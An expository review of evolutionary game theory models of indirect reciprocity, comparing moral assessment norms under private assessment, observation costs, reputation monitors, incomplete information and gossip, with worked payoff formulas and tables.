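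The researchers' explanation is that a generous donor loses c and may also lose his reputation with people who think the recipient is bad. This cannot explain the result for L1, because helping is always good under that norm. Generous L1 followers resist unconditional cooperators slightly better, but they are less likely to replace defectors, whom they now sometimes help.

Under image scoring, a donor who helps anyone, even a bad recipient, loses c but earns a good reputation. If discriminators help bad recipients with probability g, that reputation raises his chance of receiving help next time from g to 1, which is worth b(1 − g). The loss and the gain are equal when g = 1 − c/b, which is two thirds if b = 3 and c = 1. Every rare strategy then earns the same payoff, as *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) shows for this kind of generous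 scoring under public assessment. Unconditional cooperators therefore lose their advantage, but defectors do no worse than anyone else.

### Judging from the donor's point of view

In *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019) let observers judge a donor by the donor's opinion of the recipient instead of their own. Cleo would then excuse Dan for refusing to help someone he thinks is bad, even if she disagrees. Observers do this with probability E, called empathy.

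The model treats opinions as independent. If everyone is a discriminator, everyone uses stern judging, and a share p of opinions is good, then the share after the next act, before any errors, is

E + (1 − E)(p² + (1 − p)²).

The first term is E because discriminators always act on their own opinions, so an observer who adopts the donor's opinion always approves. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 1% assessment error, the formulas give these long-run results.

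| Empathy E | Good opinions | Discriminator's payoff | Rare unconditional cooperator | Rare defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 66% | 1.32 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 1.82 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 99% | 1.98 | 1.94 | 0.06 |

With full empathy, the formulas are the same as for public assessment. With E = 0.5, the share of good opinions is the same as under simple standing without empathy. Discriminators do better here than both other types because stern judging penalises help given to bad recipients, whereas unconditional cooperators did best under simple standing.

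In a population of discriminators using stern judging, selection raises empathy to a high level only if it starts above a threshold, which is below one half and falls as b/c increases. If it starts lower, empathy declines to zero and defectors take over. Simple standing cannot sustain empathy in the long run, because unconditional cooperators come to coexist with the discriminators and their presence lowers the level of empathy that selection favours until it reaches zero.

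The model also assumes that observers know what donors think of recipients. Cleo cannot safely infer Dan's opinion from his refusal, because if she assumed that every donor who refused thought badly of the recipient, she would excuse defectors too. She needs other evidence, and the obvious way to get it is to ask him, so empathy does not fully replace communication.

### Acting on other people's opinions

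A donor can also avoid blame by doing what observers would approve of. In the strategy Krellner and Han call pleasing, the donor follows other people's opinions of the recipient instead of his own. According to *Putting oneself in everybody's shoes* (2020), pleasing makes cooperation more common and more stable, even if donors consult only a few people and pay an extra cost. *Pleasing Enhances Indirect Reciprocity-Based Cooperation Under Private Assessment* (2022) reports that some of the leading eight also work under private assessment, but less well than pleasing.

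How much a donor can achieve by pleasing observers should depend on the assessment rule. Under simple standing, he can satisfy everybody by helping a recipient whom observers disagree about. Under stern judging, he can please only the majority, so observers will still disagree about him as well.

Pleasing requires donors to know other people's opinions, although a small sample is enough. The thesis *Indirect reciprocity with private assessments* (2024), which includes this work, also considers judging people only if they have promised to cooperate. This avoids many disputed judgements, but observers have to know who made a promise.

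### Watching different acts, and more of them

In 2018 Okada, Sasaki and Nakai proposed solitary observation, in which only one person observes each act and updates their opinion from it. People therefore never reach conflicting verdicts on the same act. Radzvilavicius and colleagues make the same assumption.

Solitary observation requires no knowledge of other people's opinions and makes the mathematics much easier. But people who have watched different acts still disagree, and under simple standing they disagree more than people who have all watched the same acts.

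It helps much more if each observer considers several acts before forming an opinion. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, studied a rule called "look twice, forgive once". An observer watches two of a person's acts and considers the person good if at least one of them was good. If she approves of each act with probability a, she considers the person good with probability 1 − (1 − a)².

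Suppose a community of discriminators uses stern judging with a 1% assessment error, and opinions are already in complete disorder. If observers look twice and forgive once, they condemn a donor only when they disapprove of both acts, which rarely happens to someone who follows the rule. The share of good opinions then rises from 50% to 75%, 86%, 94% and 98% over four updates, and eventually exceeds 99.9%. Observers who require both acts to be good do worse than those who watch only one, because they are more likely to see an isolated mistake.

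Michel-Mata and colleagues found that, with b/c = 5 and 2% error rates, tolerant discriminators could resist invasion by defectors and unconditional cooperators under both image scoring and stern judging. Cooperation exceeded 99.8%. But under stern judging, a rare tolerant discriminator could not invade a population of defectors.

The protection against unconditional cooperators is also very weak when errors are rare. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 1% assessment error, discriminators earn only about 0.0001 more per round than unconditional cooperators, because they refuse to help almost nobody. That difference is enough in the very large populations for which these payoffs are calculated, but in a small community unconditional cooperators could easily become common by chance.

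When the number of observations could evolve, populations usually settled on the smallest number above one, even though information was free. Better-informed observers are more likely to recognise that someone is good, so people who make fewer observations can occasionally refuse to help without losing those observers' good opinion.

### Scores in place of good and bad

*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) models reputations with more than two levels. Each observer keeps a score for every other person, usually between −5 and 5, and adds or subtracts one point after each act she judges. Anyone with a score of at least 0 counts as good. In an example from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*, Alice gives Bob a score of 4 and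 then misinterprets one of his acts. She lowers his score to 3 but still considers him good, so her mistake does not change how she judges people who help or refuse him.

Schmid and colleagues used the population size, payoffs and error rate from Hilbe and colleagues' 2018 simulations. L1 and L7, which had persisted less than a third of the time with two reputations, now persisted more than 80% of the time. L2 also stayed above 80%. L8 reached almost 70%, and its followers now helped one another. Even when observers misperceived 10% of acts, cooperation remained above 80% under L1, L2 and L7.

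L3 to L6 still failed because defectors could improve their scores by refusing to help one another. Schmid and colleagues conclude that a successful norm under private assessment must not reward such refusals.

Scores protect a norm better against defectors than against unconditional cooperators. A single unconditional cooperator replaced each of the four successful norms about 2% of the time, as often as a strategy with no advantage would. Defectors could then replace those cooperators. A norm's success therefore depended mainly on how easily it could return.

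Some evidence suggests that people judge gradually. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, asked participants to rate donors in 18 scenarios that varied the donor's act and both people's reputations. Helping moved a donor's reputation up one step on a scale of bad, neutral and good. Refusing moved it down one step, or left it unchanged if the recipient was bad. This rule is L1 with a third reputation level. In the paper's evolutionary model, players who helped both good and neutral recipients eventually prevailed, and cooperation approached 100%. But the model assumes public assessment, so it does not test whether gradual judgement limits disagreement.

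### What forgiveness costs

An observer who overlooks refusals because she may have misperceived them will also overlook real ones. Suppose that almost everybody is good, nobody makes mistakes, and one player refuses some requests at random. With b = 3 and c = 1, an honest resident earns 2 per round. The player who sometimes refuses earns the following.

| What observers use | Refuses one request in six | Refuses one request in three |
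|---|---|---|
| **The last act** | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| **Two acts, forgiving one** | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| **A score from −5 to 5** | 2.17 | 2.29 |

If observers judge people only by their last act, every refusal is unprofitable. If they look at two acts and forgive one refusal, 97% of opinions about someone who refuses one request in six are still good. If they keep a score, someone who refuses a third of all requests is judged good more than 98% of the time, because he usually earns points faster than he loses them.

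Michel-Mata and colleagues confirm that players who help with a fixed probability can invade a population in which everyone looks twice and forgives once, but a mixture of tolerant and strict discriminators can prevent this. Schmid and colleagues did not include such players in their evolutionary simulations, where the only alternatives to following a norm were always helping and never helping. They found that a moderate number of reputation levels produced more cooperation than a very fine scale, which lets defectors receive help for longer before their scores fall below 0.

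Under the condition Lee and colleagues derived for continuous reputations, halving the effect of a donor's acts on his reputation doubles the required b/c if nothing else changes. But if his old reputation carries over to make up the difference, the required b/c stays the same, because each refusal does less damage but the damage lasts longer. Gradual change alone therefore need not encourage cheating. In their model, any loss of reputation reduces the help a person receives, whereas with a cutoff between good and bad, someone well above it can refuse to help without immediately receiving less help.

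### Judging the recipient as well

Observers can also learn from how others treat a person. Kobe University (2026) describes a model of private assessment by Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues in which observers update their opinions of both the donor and the recipient. Under the most effective rule for judging recipients, observers consider someone good if they receive help and bad if they don't. If Cleo and Frank disagree about Ana and then both see Dan help her, they will both think she is good.

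Tham's team tested more than a million combinations of norms and found 61 that were evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative. All 61 updated the recipient's reputation in some way. These updates use other people's opinions, which observers infer from behaviour without having to ask. But observers can agree on something false. If Dan mistakenly refuses to help Ana, everyone watching may think badly of her, and Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion or bullying. Whether people judge recipients this way remains to be tested.

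### When judgement matches conduct

Observers may have to be less tolerant to keep out unconditional cooperators. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* examines 1,048,576 combinations of assessment and action rules in several kinds of social dilemma. It finds that the most stable cooperative norms are "consistent", meaning that a person is good if and only if he does what the norm's own action rule prescribes, at least when his partner also follows the norm. L2 and stern judging are the only consistent norms among the leading eight. Both penalise good donors who help bad recipients, and the paper finds that this penalty is necessary for resisting unconditional cooperators in every dilemma it considers.

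These results assume public assessment. Under private assessment, consistency is not enough for a rule to persist. L2 persists but stern judging fails, whether reputations are binary or scores, because only L2 lets a donor with a bad reputation regain everyone's good opinion by helping any recipient.

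## The cost of observing and who pays it

In most of the models so far, observers can look twice before judging someone, and donors can learn a stranger's reputation, without any effort. In reality, it takes work to watch what people do and report it to others, and donors have to check a recipient's reputation before deciding whether to help.

Cleo gives up time to watch Ana help Ben. She may never deal with Ana herself, so most of the benefit goes to the people who do, and each of them would rather leave the watching to Cleo. Reporting what she saw has the same drawback, and it can also help a competitor. In *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, participants shared less about their trading partners when sharing cost them money or when they had to compete with one another.

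Unlike watching and reporting, checking can save the donor from wasting help on a bad recipient. But it also discourages defection, and this benefits people who never check anyone.

### What checking is worth

Let k be the cost of checking one recipient. Discriminators pay it and unconditional cooperators don't. Under simple standing, discriminators gain over unconditional cooperators only by refusing bad recipients, which saves them c each time. Per round, checking is therefore worth

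c × (the share of players who are bad).

In the population of 60% discriminators, 20% unconditional cooperators and 20% defectors, 17% of players are bad at any moment, so with c = 1, checking is worth 0.17. Under the stricter version of standing, where defectors always stay bad, it is worth 0.2. If the cost of checking, k, is higher than the value of checking, unconditional cooperators earn more than discriminators even though a fifth of the population defects.

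Checking is worth less as defectors become rarer, and once none are left, it is a net loss for any positive k. The following payoffs are for simple standing with b = 3, c = 1, k = 0.05 and no mistakes.

| Discriminators / unconditional cooperators / defectors | Discriminator | Unconditional cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60% / 20% / 20%** | 1.52 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| **60% / 40% / almost none** | 1.95 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
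| **30% / 70% / almost none** | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| **30% / 50% / 20%** | 1.52 | 1.40 | 1.65 |

Discriminators do best in the first population, and the defectors die out. Discriminators then spend 0.05 per round on checking people who are all good, so unconditional cooperators gradually replace them. Without a checking cost, this replacement happened only by drift, but now selection favors the cooperators. Once discriminators make up less than a third of the population, defectors can invade. Their arrival makes checking worthwhile again, and in the last row both defectors and discriminators earn more than the average. If the discriminators recover soon enough, they drive the defectors out and the cycle begins again.

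All three types would earn the same if 5% of players were bad and 35% of the population were discriminators. But the formulas imply that selection pushes a large population away from this balance in growing swings, until defectors take over. A few discriminators cannot displace them, because in a population of only discriminators and defectors, discriminators must make up about 36% to earn more than defectors.

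Mistakes can prevent this because they leave some people with bad reputations even when there are no defectors. If one in ten attempts to help fails, about 9% of people are bad at any moment under simple standing, and checking is worth about 0.08. At k = 0.05, discriminators then do 0.03 better than unconditional cooperators. If only one attempt in a hundred fails, checking is worth 0.01, which is less than the same k. A community that makes few mistakes can therefore keep its discriminators only if k is very small.

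Norms that penalise helping bad recipients make checking more valuable, because someone who helps without checking risks his own reputation. Under stern judging, checking is worth 0.56 in the 60/20/20 population, of which 0.2 comes from refusing bad recipients and 0.36 from having a better reputation than unconditional cooperators. If everyone discriminates and 1% of people are bad by mistake, checking is worth about 0.04, four times as much as under simple standing, but it is still worth nothing if nobody is ever bad.

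### Watching for other people's benefit

Watching and reporting bring no such return in the model of Suzuki and Kimura (2013), in *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer*. An observer witnesses each player's act and decides whether to pay a cost, c<sub>R</sub>, to update that player's reputation and spread the news. An observer's payoff per round is

(payoff from the game) − c<sub>R</sub> × (probability of reporting).

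Reporting changes other people's reputations but not the reporter's own, so it doesn't affect the reporter's payoff from the game. Someone who never reports therefore always does better than someone who otherwise behaves identically but sometimes bears the cost of reporting. This holds for every assessment rule up to the third order and for any ratio of b to c. Selection therefore removes reporting, and without reports people have no reputations to protect.

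The size of c<sub>R</sub> doesn't matter because the reporter gains nothing that could outweigh it. Real populations are finite, though, so chance might keep reporting from dying out if its cost were low enough. Suzuki and Kimura therefore also simulated 200 players with scores from −5 to 5, setting the benefit of help at 1. When reporting was free, cooperation increased as the cost of helping fell and as players had more encounters. When reporting cost 0.01, cooperation did not evolve under image scoring, simple standing or stern judging. It also failed to evolve when the recipient, instead of an onlooker, had to report what the donor had done.

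One remedy is to give people a bad reputation for failing to report. In a further simulation, a second observer could accept a cost to check on the first, whose score rose if he reported and fell if he didn't. Cooperation evolved only when this second check was free. Otherwise, players who left the checking to others did better than those who did it, so the original problem recurred among the second observers. Economists call this a second-order free-rider problem, in which people who help to enforce a rule bear a cost that others avoid.

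Suzuki and Kimura suggest several possible solutions. Groups with many reporters might cooperate more and outcompete other groups, or reporters might cluster together on a social network. In a small community, people may see enough for themselves without any reports. People may also report for reasons that the model leaves out. For example, *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) cites an experiment in which participants shared helpful information even though they gained nothing by it.

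### Giving non-payers a bad reputation

Everyone could also pay an institution to do the watching. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) models a central system that judges every act and publishes one list of reputations. Paying discriminators contribute an amount f per round to the system and help people listed as good. Evading discriminators use the same list but don't contribute, and neither do unconditional cooperators and defectors.

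If the list records only how donors treat recipients, paying and evading discriminators have equally good reputations. They give and receive the same amount of help, so

(payer's payoff) − (evader's payoff) = −f.

Evaders replace payers whatever the value of f, and the system loses its funding.

Sasaki and colleagues solve this by adding a stage before each round in which everyone can pay into a central account. The system labels those who pay "nice" and those who don't "nasty". Discriminators help only people who are both good and nice, so only unconditional cooperators help evaders.

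Suppose that almost everyone pays and that a proportion e of attempts to help fails. Under simple standing and stern judging, a proportion 1/(1 + e) of payers are good. Each payer therefore gives and receives help with probability (1 − e)/(1 + e), while a rare defector receives none and earns 0. Payers can resist every other strategy in the model if

(b − c)(1 − e)/(1 + e) > f.

With b = 3, c = 1 and 1% of attempts failing, people will keep paying f as long as it is below 1.96, which is nearly all they gain from cooperating. If 10% of attempts fail, the limit is still 1.64. The limit is the same under both rules because they differ only on donors who help a bad or nasty recipient, and no discriminator does that.

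The contribution can be so large because anyone who withholds it loses all the help discriminators would have given him. This also makes the scheme easier to start. In a population of payers and defectors with f = 0.2 and e = 0.01, payers do better once they make up more than about 10%, because they spend almost nothing on defectors. The threshold is higher when cooperation produces less, reaching about 61% with b = 1.5, c = 1 and f = 0.3. When Sasaki and colleagues considered all four strategies at these values, payers took over from about 61.5% of possible starting mixtures. The other mixtures ended with defectors and evading discriminators, who never help one another because none of them has paid.

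### Who checks the payers

Somebody still has to find out who has paid. Sasaki and colleagues assume that the system does this automatically, as a utility company does when it collects its bills. Their results remain similar if it sometimes records a payment incorrectly. This automatic recording is the main difference from Suzuki and Kimura's second observers, who had to spend something to find out whether the first observer had done his work. Paying into a central account leaves a record, but watching someone usually doesn't, so the solution depends on requiring people to pay instead of requiring them to watch.

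Discriminators also have to enforce the penalty, but some might pay their own contribution and still help evaders who are otherwise good. When everyone pays, these lenient payers earn the same as strict ones, so they can become common by drift, just as unconditional cooperators can. Evasion would then become profitable. Preliminary results from Sasaki and colleagues suggest that mistakes can give strict payers an advantage. If the system wrongly lists a few payers as nasty, a strict payer saves c by refusing to help them. This advantage shrinks as mistakes become rarer, so with a very accurate payment record, there could be little to stop lenient payers from spreading.

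Even if everyone pays, they have to trust that the institution will spend the money on observing people. In the model, the central system assesses every act and has no interests of its own, but a real institution could collect the contributions and invent the reputations without observing anyone.

### Monitors who can invent their reports

Nakamura and Dieckmann allow for this kind of fraud. They point out that information is expensive to collect but cheap to copy, so a few specialists can watch on behalf of many people, as credit agencies do. In their model, two monitors sell reputations to discriminators for a fee. Each monitor observes only a fraction of acts. For the rest, it invents a reputation at random, with the probability of "good" equal to the current share of good people. If 90% of people are good, an invented entry is "good" 90% of the time and correct 82% of the time.

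Inventing entries costs nothing, but the cost of observing rises steeply with the share of acts observed. In one set of simulations with c = 1, a monitor's cost is 0.01 for observing half of all acts, 0.09 for 90% and 0.99 for 99%.

Clients cannot directly identify an invented entry, so they judge the monitors by how much they themselves earn. Occasionally, one monitor slightly changes its fee or the proportion of acts it observes. The clients of both monitors then compare their payoffs and vote. The votes show how many clients each monitor stands to gain or lose, and the monitor with the worse prospects tends to copy its rival. Observing more acts costs a monitor more, but it wins votes if the better information raises its clients' payoffs.

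Voting also limits the fee. A monitor that charges slightly more earns more from each client but loses votes. These effects balance when the fee is 1/α, where α measures how strongly votes respond to differences in clients' payoffs. With α = 10 the fee is 0.1, but with α = 1 it would be 1, as much as the cost of helping, and few people could afford to discriminate. This is one reason cooperation in the model requires strong competition between monitors. Players must also change their strategies more slowly than their votes, or they may give up discriminating before the monitors have improved.

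When both monitors used image scoring, cooperation always collapsed, even if everyone started as a discriminator. The monitors watched more at first, but discriminators lost their good reputations by refusing to help recipients with bad ones. The monitors then gradually stopped watching, and defectors took over.

Under simple standing and stern judging, accurate monitoring could develop from nothing. In simulations with b = 10, c = 1 and a 10% assessment error, it did so when half of the players were discriminators and half were defectors. It failed when only 30% were discriminators. The two rules differed in other ways:

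| | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| **Competition needed between monitors** | Stronger | Weaker |
| **Proportion of acts that monitors observe** | Lower, and falls as watching becomes more expensive | Close to all |
| **Cooperation once established** | Higher | Lower |
| **Benefit needed if watching becomes more expensive** | Rises | Stays the same |

Stern judging needs a lot of observation because disagreements between monitors spread, as they do between private observers. The monitors' clients therefore pay for more observation and still cooperate less.

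When the monitors use different rules, however, stern judging always defeats simple standing. Clients of the stricter monitor refuse to help more people, while clients of the more lenient one go on helping them. The stricter monitor's clients therefore earn more, so it wins the vote. Because the vote depends on payoffs, the winning rule need not be the one that would produce the most cooperation if both monitors used it. Stern judging can itself lose to image scoring when defectors are common, and image scoring loses to simple standing.

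The monitors in this model invent entries only to save effort. Nakamura and Dieckmann acknowledge that real monitors might also take bribes for favourable reports. Clients would probably find bribery harder to detect, because a bribed monitor can be accurate about everyone except those who pay it. The model also has only two monitors, so it cannot show whether one of many competitors would eventually dominate the market.

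### Missing observations and missing reputations

A monitor who skips some observations but doesn't make up reports leaves gaps in the record. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* studies a model in which a recipient's reputation can be good, bad or unknown, both to donors and to observers. Donors can follow 8 action rules and observers 64 assessment rules. Of the 512 combinations, a combination can sustain cooperation only if its donors help good and unknown recipients and refuse bad ones.

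If the donor and the observer always have the same information, this behaviour is stable under extended versions of simple standing, stern judging and shunning. Under all three, helping an unknown recipient is good and refusing to help one is bad. The basic condition is again that the probability of knowing a reputation must exceed c/b.

Refusals are harder to judge when the donor may know something the observer doesn't. Dan may refuse Eve because he knows she is bad, while Cleo knows nothing about her. If Cleo treats the refusal as suspicious, she may blame Dan unfairly, but if she excuses it, defectors can refuse anyone she doesn't know without losing their reputations. Seven assessment rules sustain cooperation in the analysis, four suspicious and three trustful. Three of the suspicious rules work with relatively little information, while the trustful ones are more efficient when they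 work.

Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, show that it matters a great deal which information is missing. They compare two cases with public assessment. In the first, observers see an act with probability q, and the donor keeps his old reputation if they miss it. In the second, observers see every act, but the recipient's reputation is available with probability q and is otherwise unknown to everybody.

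When observers miss acts, a donor who refuses a good recipient is less likely to get a bad reputation, but if he gets one, he keeps it until somebody sees him act again, which takes 1/q rounds on average. He loses b in each of those rounds, so his expected loss is q × b/q = b, whatever the value of q. When reputations may be unavailable, observers always record his refusal, but the next donor knows about it only with probability q, so his expected loss is qb. With b = 3 and c = 1, the losses are as follows.

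| Probability q | Expected loss from a refusal if observers miss acts | Expected loss from a refusal if reputations are unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 3 |
| **0.5** | 3 | 1.5 |
| **0.3** | 3 | 0.9 |
| **0.1** | 3 | 0.3 |

A refusal saves 1, so cooperation fails in the last column once q falls below one third. Missed acts do not affect the condition for stability, which helps explain why q does not appear in the condition derived by Lee and colleagues. They defined q as the chance that an observer sees an interaction.

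A community that wants to save effort should therefore cut back on watching before it lets reputations become hard to find. Not checking a reputation has the same effect as being unable to find it. If discriminators check only some recipients and help the rest, the proportion they check replaces q and must exceed c/b. For the same reason, discriminators in the cycle described earlier protected the population from defectors only while they made up more than a third of it.

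This conclusion holds only if people stay in the community long enough for their reputations to reflect their behavior. If observers see one act in ten, someone with a bad reputation has to wait ten rounds on average to restore it, and he may have no reason to try if he expects to leave sooner. The conclusion also requires everyone to share the same opinions, because under private assessment fewer observations lead to more disagreement.

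Kim and Murase also consider donors who can punish a bad recipient instead of just refusing to help him. If a donor can give up 0.5 to make a bad recipient lose 4, a bad reputation lowers its holder's payoff by 7 instead of 3. Cooperation then requires reputations to be available at least 14% of the time, compared with 33% without punishment. Donors still have to treat unknown recipients as good. Punishment reduces donors' payoffs only slightly overall because bad players are rare. If frequent errors give many people undeserved bad reputations, punishment can leave everybody worse off than if nobody cooperated.

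### Donors who know when they are being watched

Missed observations harm cooperation more when donors can predict them. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) combines public encounters, which observers always see, with private ones, which they see with probability q. An honest discriminator behaves the same way in both, while a hypocrite helps good recipients in public and refuses everybody in private.

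A private refusal saves c and leads to a bad reputation with probability q. The bad reputation lasts until the next act that somebody sees. If observers see a proportion v of all acts, public and private together, that takes 1/v rounds on average. Honesty is therefore stable, under suitable assessment rules, if

bq/v > c.

Suppose that b = 3, c = 1 and observers see 30% of private acts. If half of all encounters are public, v is 0.65 and a private refusal brings an expected loss of 1.38. This is more than the 1 saved by refusing, so honesty is the better strategy. If 90% are public, v is 0.93 and the expected loss falls to 0.97, so hypocrisy is better. Making more encounters public can encourage cheating in the remaining private ones, because a hypocrite who gets caught can soon restore his reputation by helping in public.

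## How gossip brings opinions into agreement

People can learn about a stranger by asking somebody who has watched him. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* defines gossip as communication about a person who is absent or unaware of what the others are saying, and describes it as an easier and less risky way to gather information than first-hand experience. Gossip also makes people agree, even when what they hear is wrong. In this section, gossip means copying another person's opinion, and nobody lies.

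### Why a shared mistake does less damage

Suppose 100 people use stern judging and all think well of one another, until Dan wrongly concludes that Ana is bad. If he keeps this to himself, his one wrong opinion leads to further disagreements whenever he deals with Ana or watches someone else do so. If everybody copies his opinion, 99 opinions are wrong, but the mistake causes no further disagreements. People who refuse to help Ana stay good because everyone considers the refusal justified, and she can restore her reputation by helping someone good.

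A simplified calculation illustrates how much agreement matters. In a large community of discriminators, let p be the share of opinions that are good and s the correlation between two people's opinions of the same person. If s is 0, their opinions are independent, and if it is 1, they always agree. Two people disagree about a third with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − s). Under stern judging, an observer approves of a discriminator exactly when they agree about the recipient, so without errors the next share of good opinions is

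1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − s).

If s stays fixed, p settles at 1/(2(1 − s)) when s is below one half and at 1 when s is above it. The threshold is one half because, when almost all opinions are good, each bad opinion leads to about 2(1 − s) new bad ones in the next round. That is two if opinions are independent, but fewer than one if s is above one half, so bad opinions then die out. A 1% assessment error changes the long-run share of good opinions only slightly, except when s is near one half.

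| Correlation s | No errors | 1% assessment error |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 50% |
| **0.25** | 67% | 66% |
| **0.5** | 100% | 91% |
| **0.75** | 100% | 98% |
| **1** | 100% | 99% |

Agreement can therefore matter more than accuracy. If people always agree but misjudge one act in ten, 90% of opinions are good. If their opinions are independent, only half are good, even if they misjudge one act in a thousand.

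### Asking peers or a single source

Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculate how much gossip produces a given amount of agreement. In each period of their model, everyone judges each donor by one randomly chosen act. People then gossip in one of two ways before they observe again.

With peer gossip, everyone repeatedly picks a random peer and adopts that peer's opinion of the person under discussion. After T rounds in a population of N, the correlation is s = 1 − e<sup>−T/N</sup>. With a single source, the source is one randomly chosen person, and each listener adopts the source's opinion of a given person with probability Q. Two people are certain to agree if both adopt the source's opinion, so s = Q². The two kinds of gossip have the same effect on cooperation whenever they produce the same s. Kawakatsu and colleagues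 also show that Q² plays the same role as empathy in the model of Radzvilavicius and colleagues, although copying an opinion doesn't require an observer to know what the donor thinks.

For 100 people using stern judging, with a 2% assessment error and 2% of attempts to help failing, the formulas give the following results.

| Rounds of peer gossip | Equivalent chance of consulting a single source | Good opinions |
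|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0% | 50% |
| **12** | 34% | 56% |
| **40** | 57% | 70% |
| **100** | 80% | 90% |
| **300** | 97% | 96% |

Peer gossip is slow because one round brings two people into agreement only if they copy the same peer, or two peers who already agree. To reach 90%, everyone has to replace each opinion 100 times between observations, whereas people with a common source reach the same level if they consult it 80% of the time. The number of rounds grows in proportion to the population, so 1,000 people would need 1,000 rounds.

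Discriminators using stern judging can resist both defectors and unconditional cooperators once gossip exceeds a minimum. With the same error rates and b/c = 5, the minimum is 12 rounds for 100 people, or about a one-third chance of consulting a single source. With b/c = 3, it rises to 21 rounds or a 43% chance. More errors of either kind increase the minimum, but if errors are very rare it simplifies to

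s > c/(2b).

The minimum of 12 rounds of gossip keeps discriminators from being invaded but doesn't produce much cooperation, and only 56% of opinions are good. Gossip also doesn't make it easy for cooperation to get started. With b/c = 5 and 40 rounds of gossip, Kawakatsu and colleagues found that discriminators take over from many starting mixtures, but a population of defectors remains stable.

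Listeners can also mishear. If they adopt the opposite opinion once in 400 times, 100 rounds of gossip in a population of 100 reduce the average share of people who think well of someone from 90% to 74%. However long the gossip continues, two people still hold different opinions of a quarter of the others. These errors therefore make cooperation harder to stabilise, and more gossip cannot fully compensate for them.

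When copying errors are fairly rare, a tendency to turn bad reports into good ones reduces the amount of gossip that stern judging needs. When errors are more common, a slight tendency to turn good reports into bad ones makes cooperation less stable, but a strong tendency makes it more stable because people agree more quickly. A strong bias in either direction can work better than perfect copying. Under simple standing, only a bias towards good reports makes it easier to resist defectors.

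### What a donor can infer from his own opinion

In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) explain why agreement matters, whether it comes from gossip, shared observation or a public institution. Their model needs only the share of opinions that are good and the probability that one person thinks well of somebody given that another person does. These two quantities also determine the correlation s.

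Suppose that Ana thinks Ben is bad and has to decide whether to help him while Cleo watches. Ana's reputation depends on what Cleo thinks of Ben. If opinions are independent, Ana can't use her own opinion of Ben to predict Cleo's, so she has no reason to treat Ben differently from anyone else. She should help everybody if helping improves her reputation enough to make up for what she gives up by helping, and nobody otherwise.

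Murase and Hilbe prove from this that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent. At best, all strategies earn the same, as under generous scoring. The result also holds for reputations with more than two levels. It is consistent with the success of "look twice, forgive once" against defectors and unconditional cooperators. Players who help at random as often as the rule's followers do can still enter a population that follows this rule, because observers with independent opinions cannot tell them apart from the followers.

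Once opinions are correlated, Ana's opinion helps her predict Cleo's. If Ana thinks Ben is bad, Cleo thinks he is good with probability p(1 − s). Under simple standing, refusing Ben saves Ana c but costs her b whenever Cleo disagrees, so refusing is worthwhile only if

bp(1 − s) < c.

When errors are rare, p is close to 1 and s has to exceed 1 − c/b. Stern judging has the lower requirement found above, so the requirements at very low error rates compare as follows.

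| b/c | Minimum s for stern judging | Good opinions at this minimum | Minimum s for simple standing | Good opinions at this minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.25 | 67% | 0.50 | Nearly 100% |
| **3** | 0.17 | 60% | 0.67 | Nearly 100% |
| **5** | 0.10 | 56% | 0.80 | Nearly 100% |

Stern judging needs agreement to keep out defectors, who are less of a threat when the benefit is high. Simple standing needs it to keep out unconditional cooperators, and a higher benefit means that players lose more by refusing someone whom others think is good. Falling short of the minimum agreement is also less serious under simple standing, because unconditional cooperators can then coexist with discriminators. Murase and Hilbe caution that nobody knows whether such a mixture can resist a wider range of strategies.

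Gossip helps most under stern judging, where it can raise the share of good opinions from one half to nearly all. Under simple standing, most opinions are good even without gossip, and gossip mainly widens the range of benefits at which discriminators are stable. Gossip doesn't help under image scoring because observers ignore their opinion of the recipient.

Watching the same acts is a poor substitute for copying another person's opinion. If everyone sees every act and errors are rare, s is about one half under simple standing, which reproduces Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's limit of b = 2c. Under stern judging, s is 0 because people who disagree about a recipient draw opposite conclusions from the same act. Gossip can end such a disagreement because one person adopts the other's conclusion.

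These minimums apply to invaders who act differently but judge others by the same rule as everyone else. Murase and Hilbe point out that someone who judges by a different rule might still invade if that rule brought his opinions closer to other people's.

### Groups that agree internally

Gossip often stays within a group of people who share a language, religion or political affiliation. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022) divide a population into groups whose members all hold the same opinion of any given person. Each group observes and makes mistakes separately, but people still play with members of every group.

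With two equal groups, stern judging and 2% error rates, people think well of 97% of their own group but only 47% of the other. Overall, 72% of opinions are good, compared with 96% in a single group. The formulas give 65% for three groups and 59% for five. Discriminators can resist defectors only if at least 67% of opinions are good when b/c = 2, or 60% when b/c = 3, so the population can contain at most two groups in the first case and four in the second. Under simple standing, two groups think much better of each other, with people thinking well of 96% of their own group and 90% of the other.

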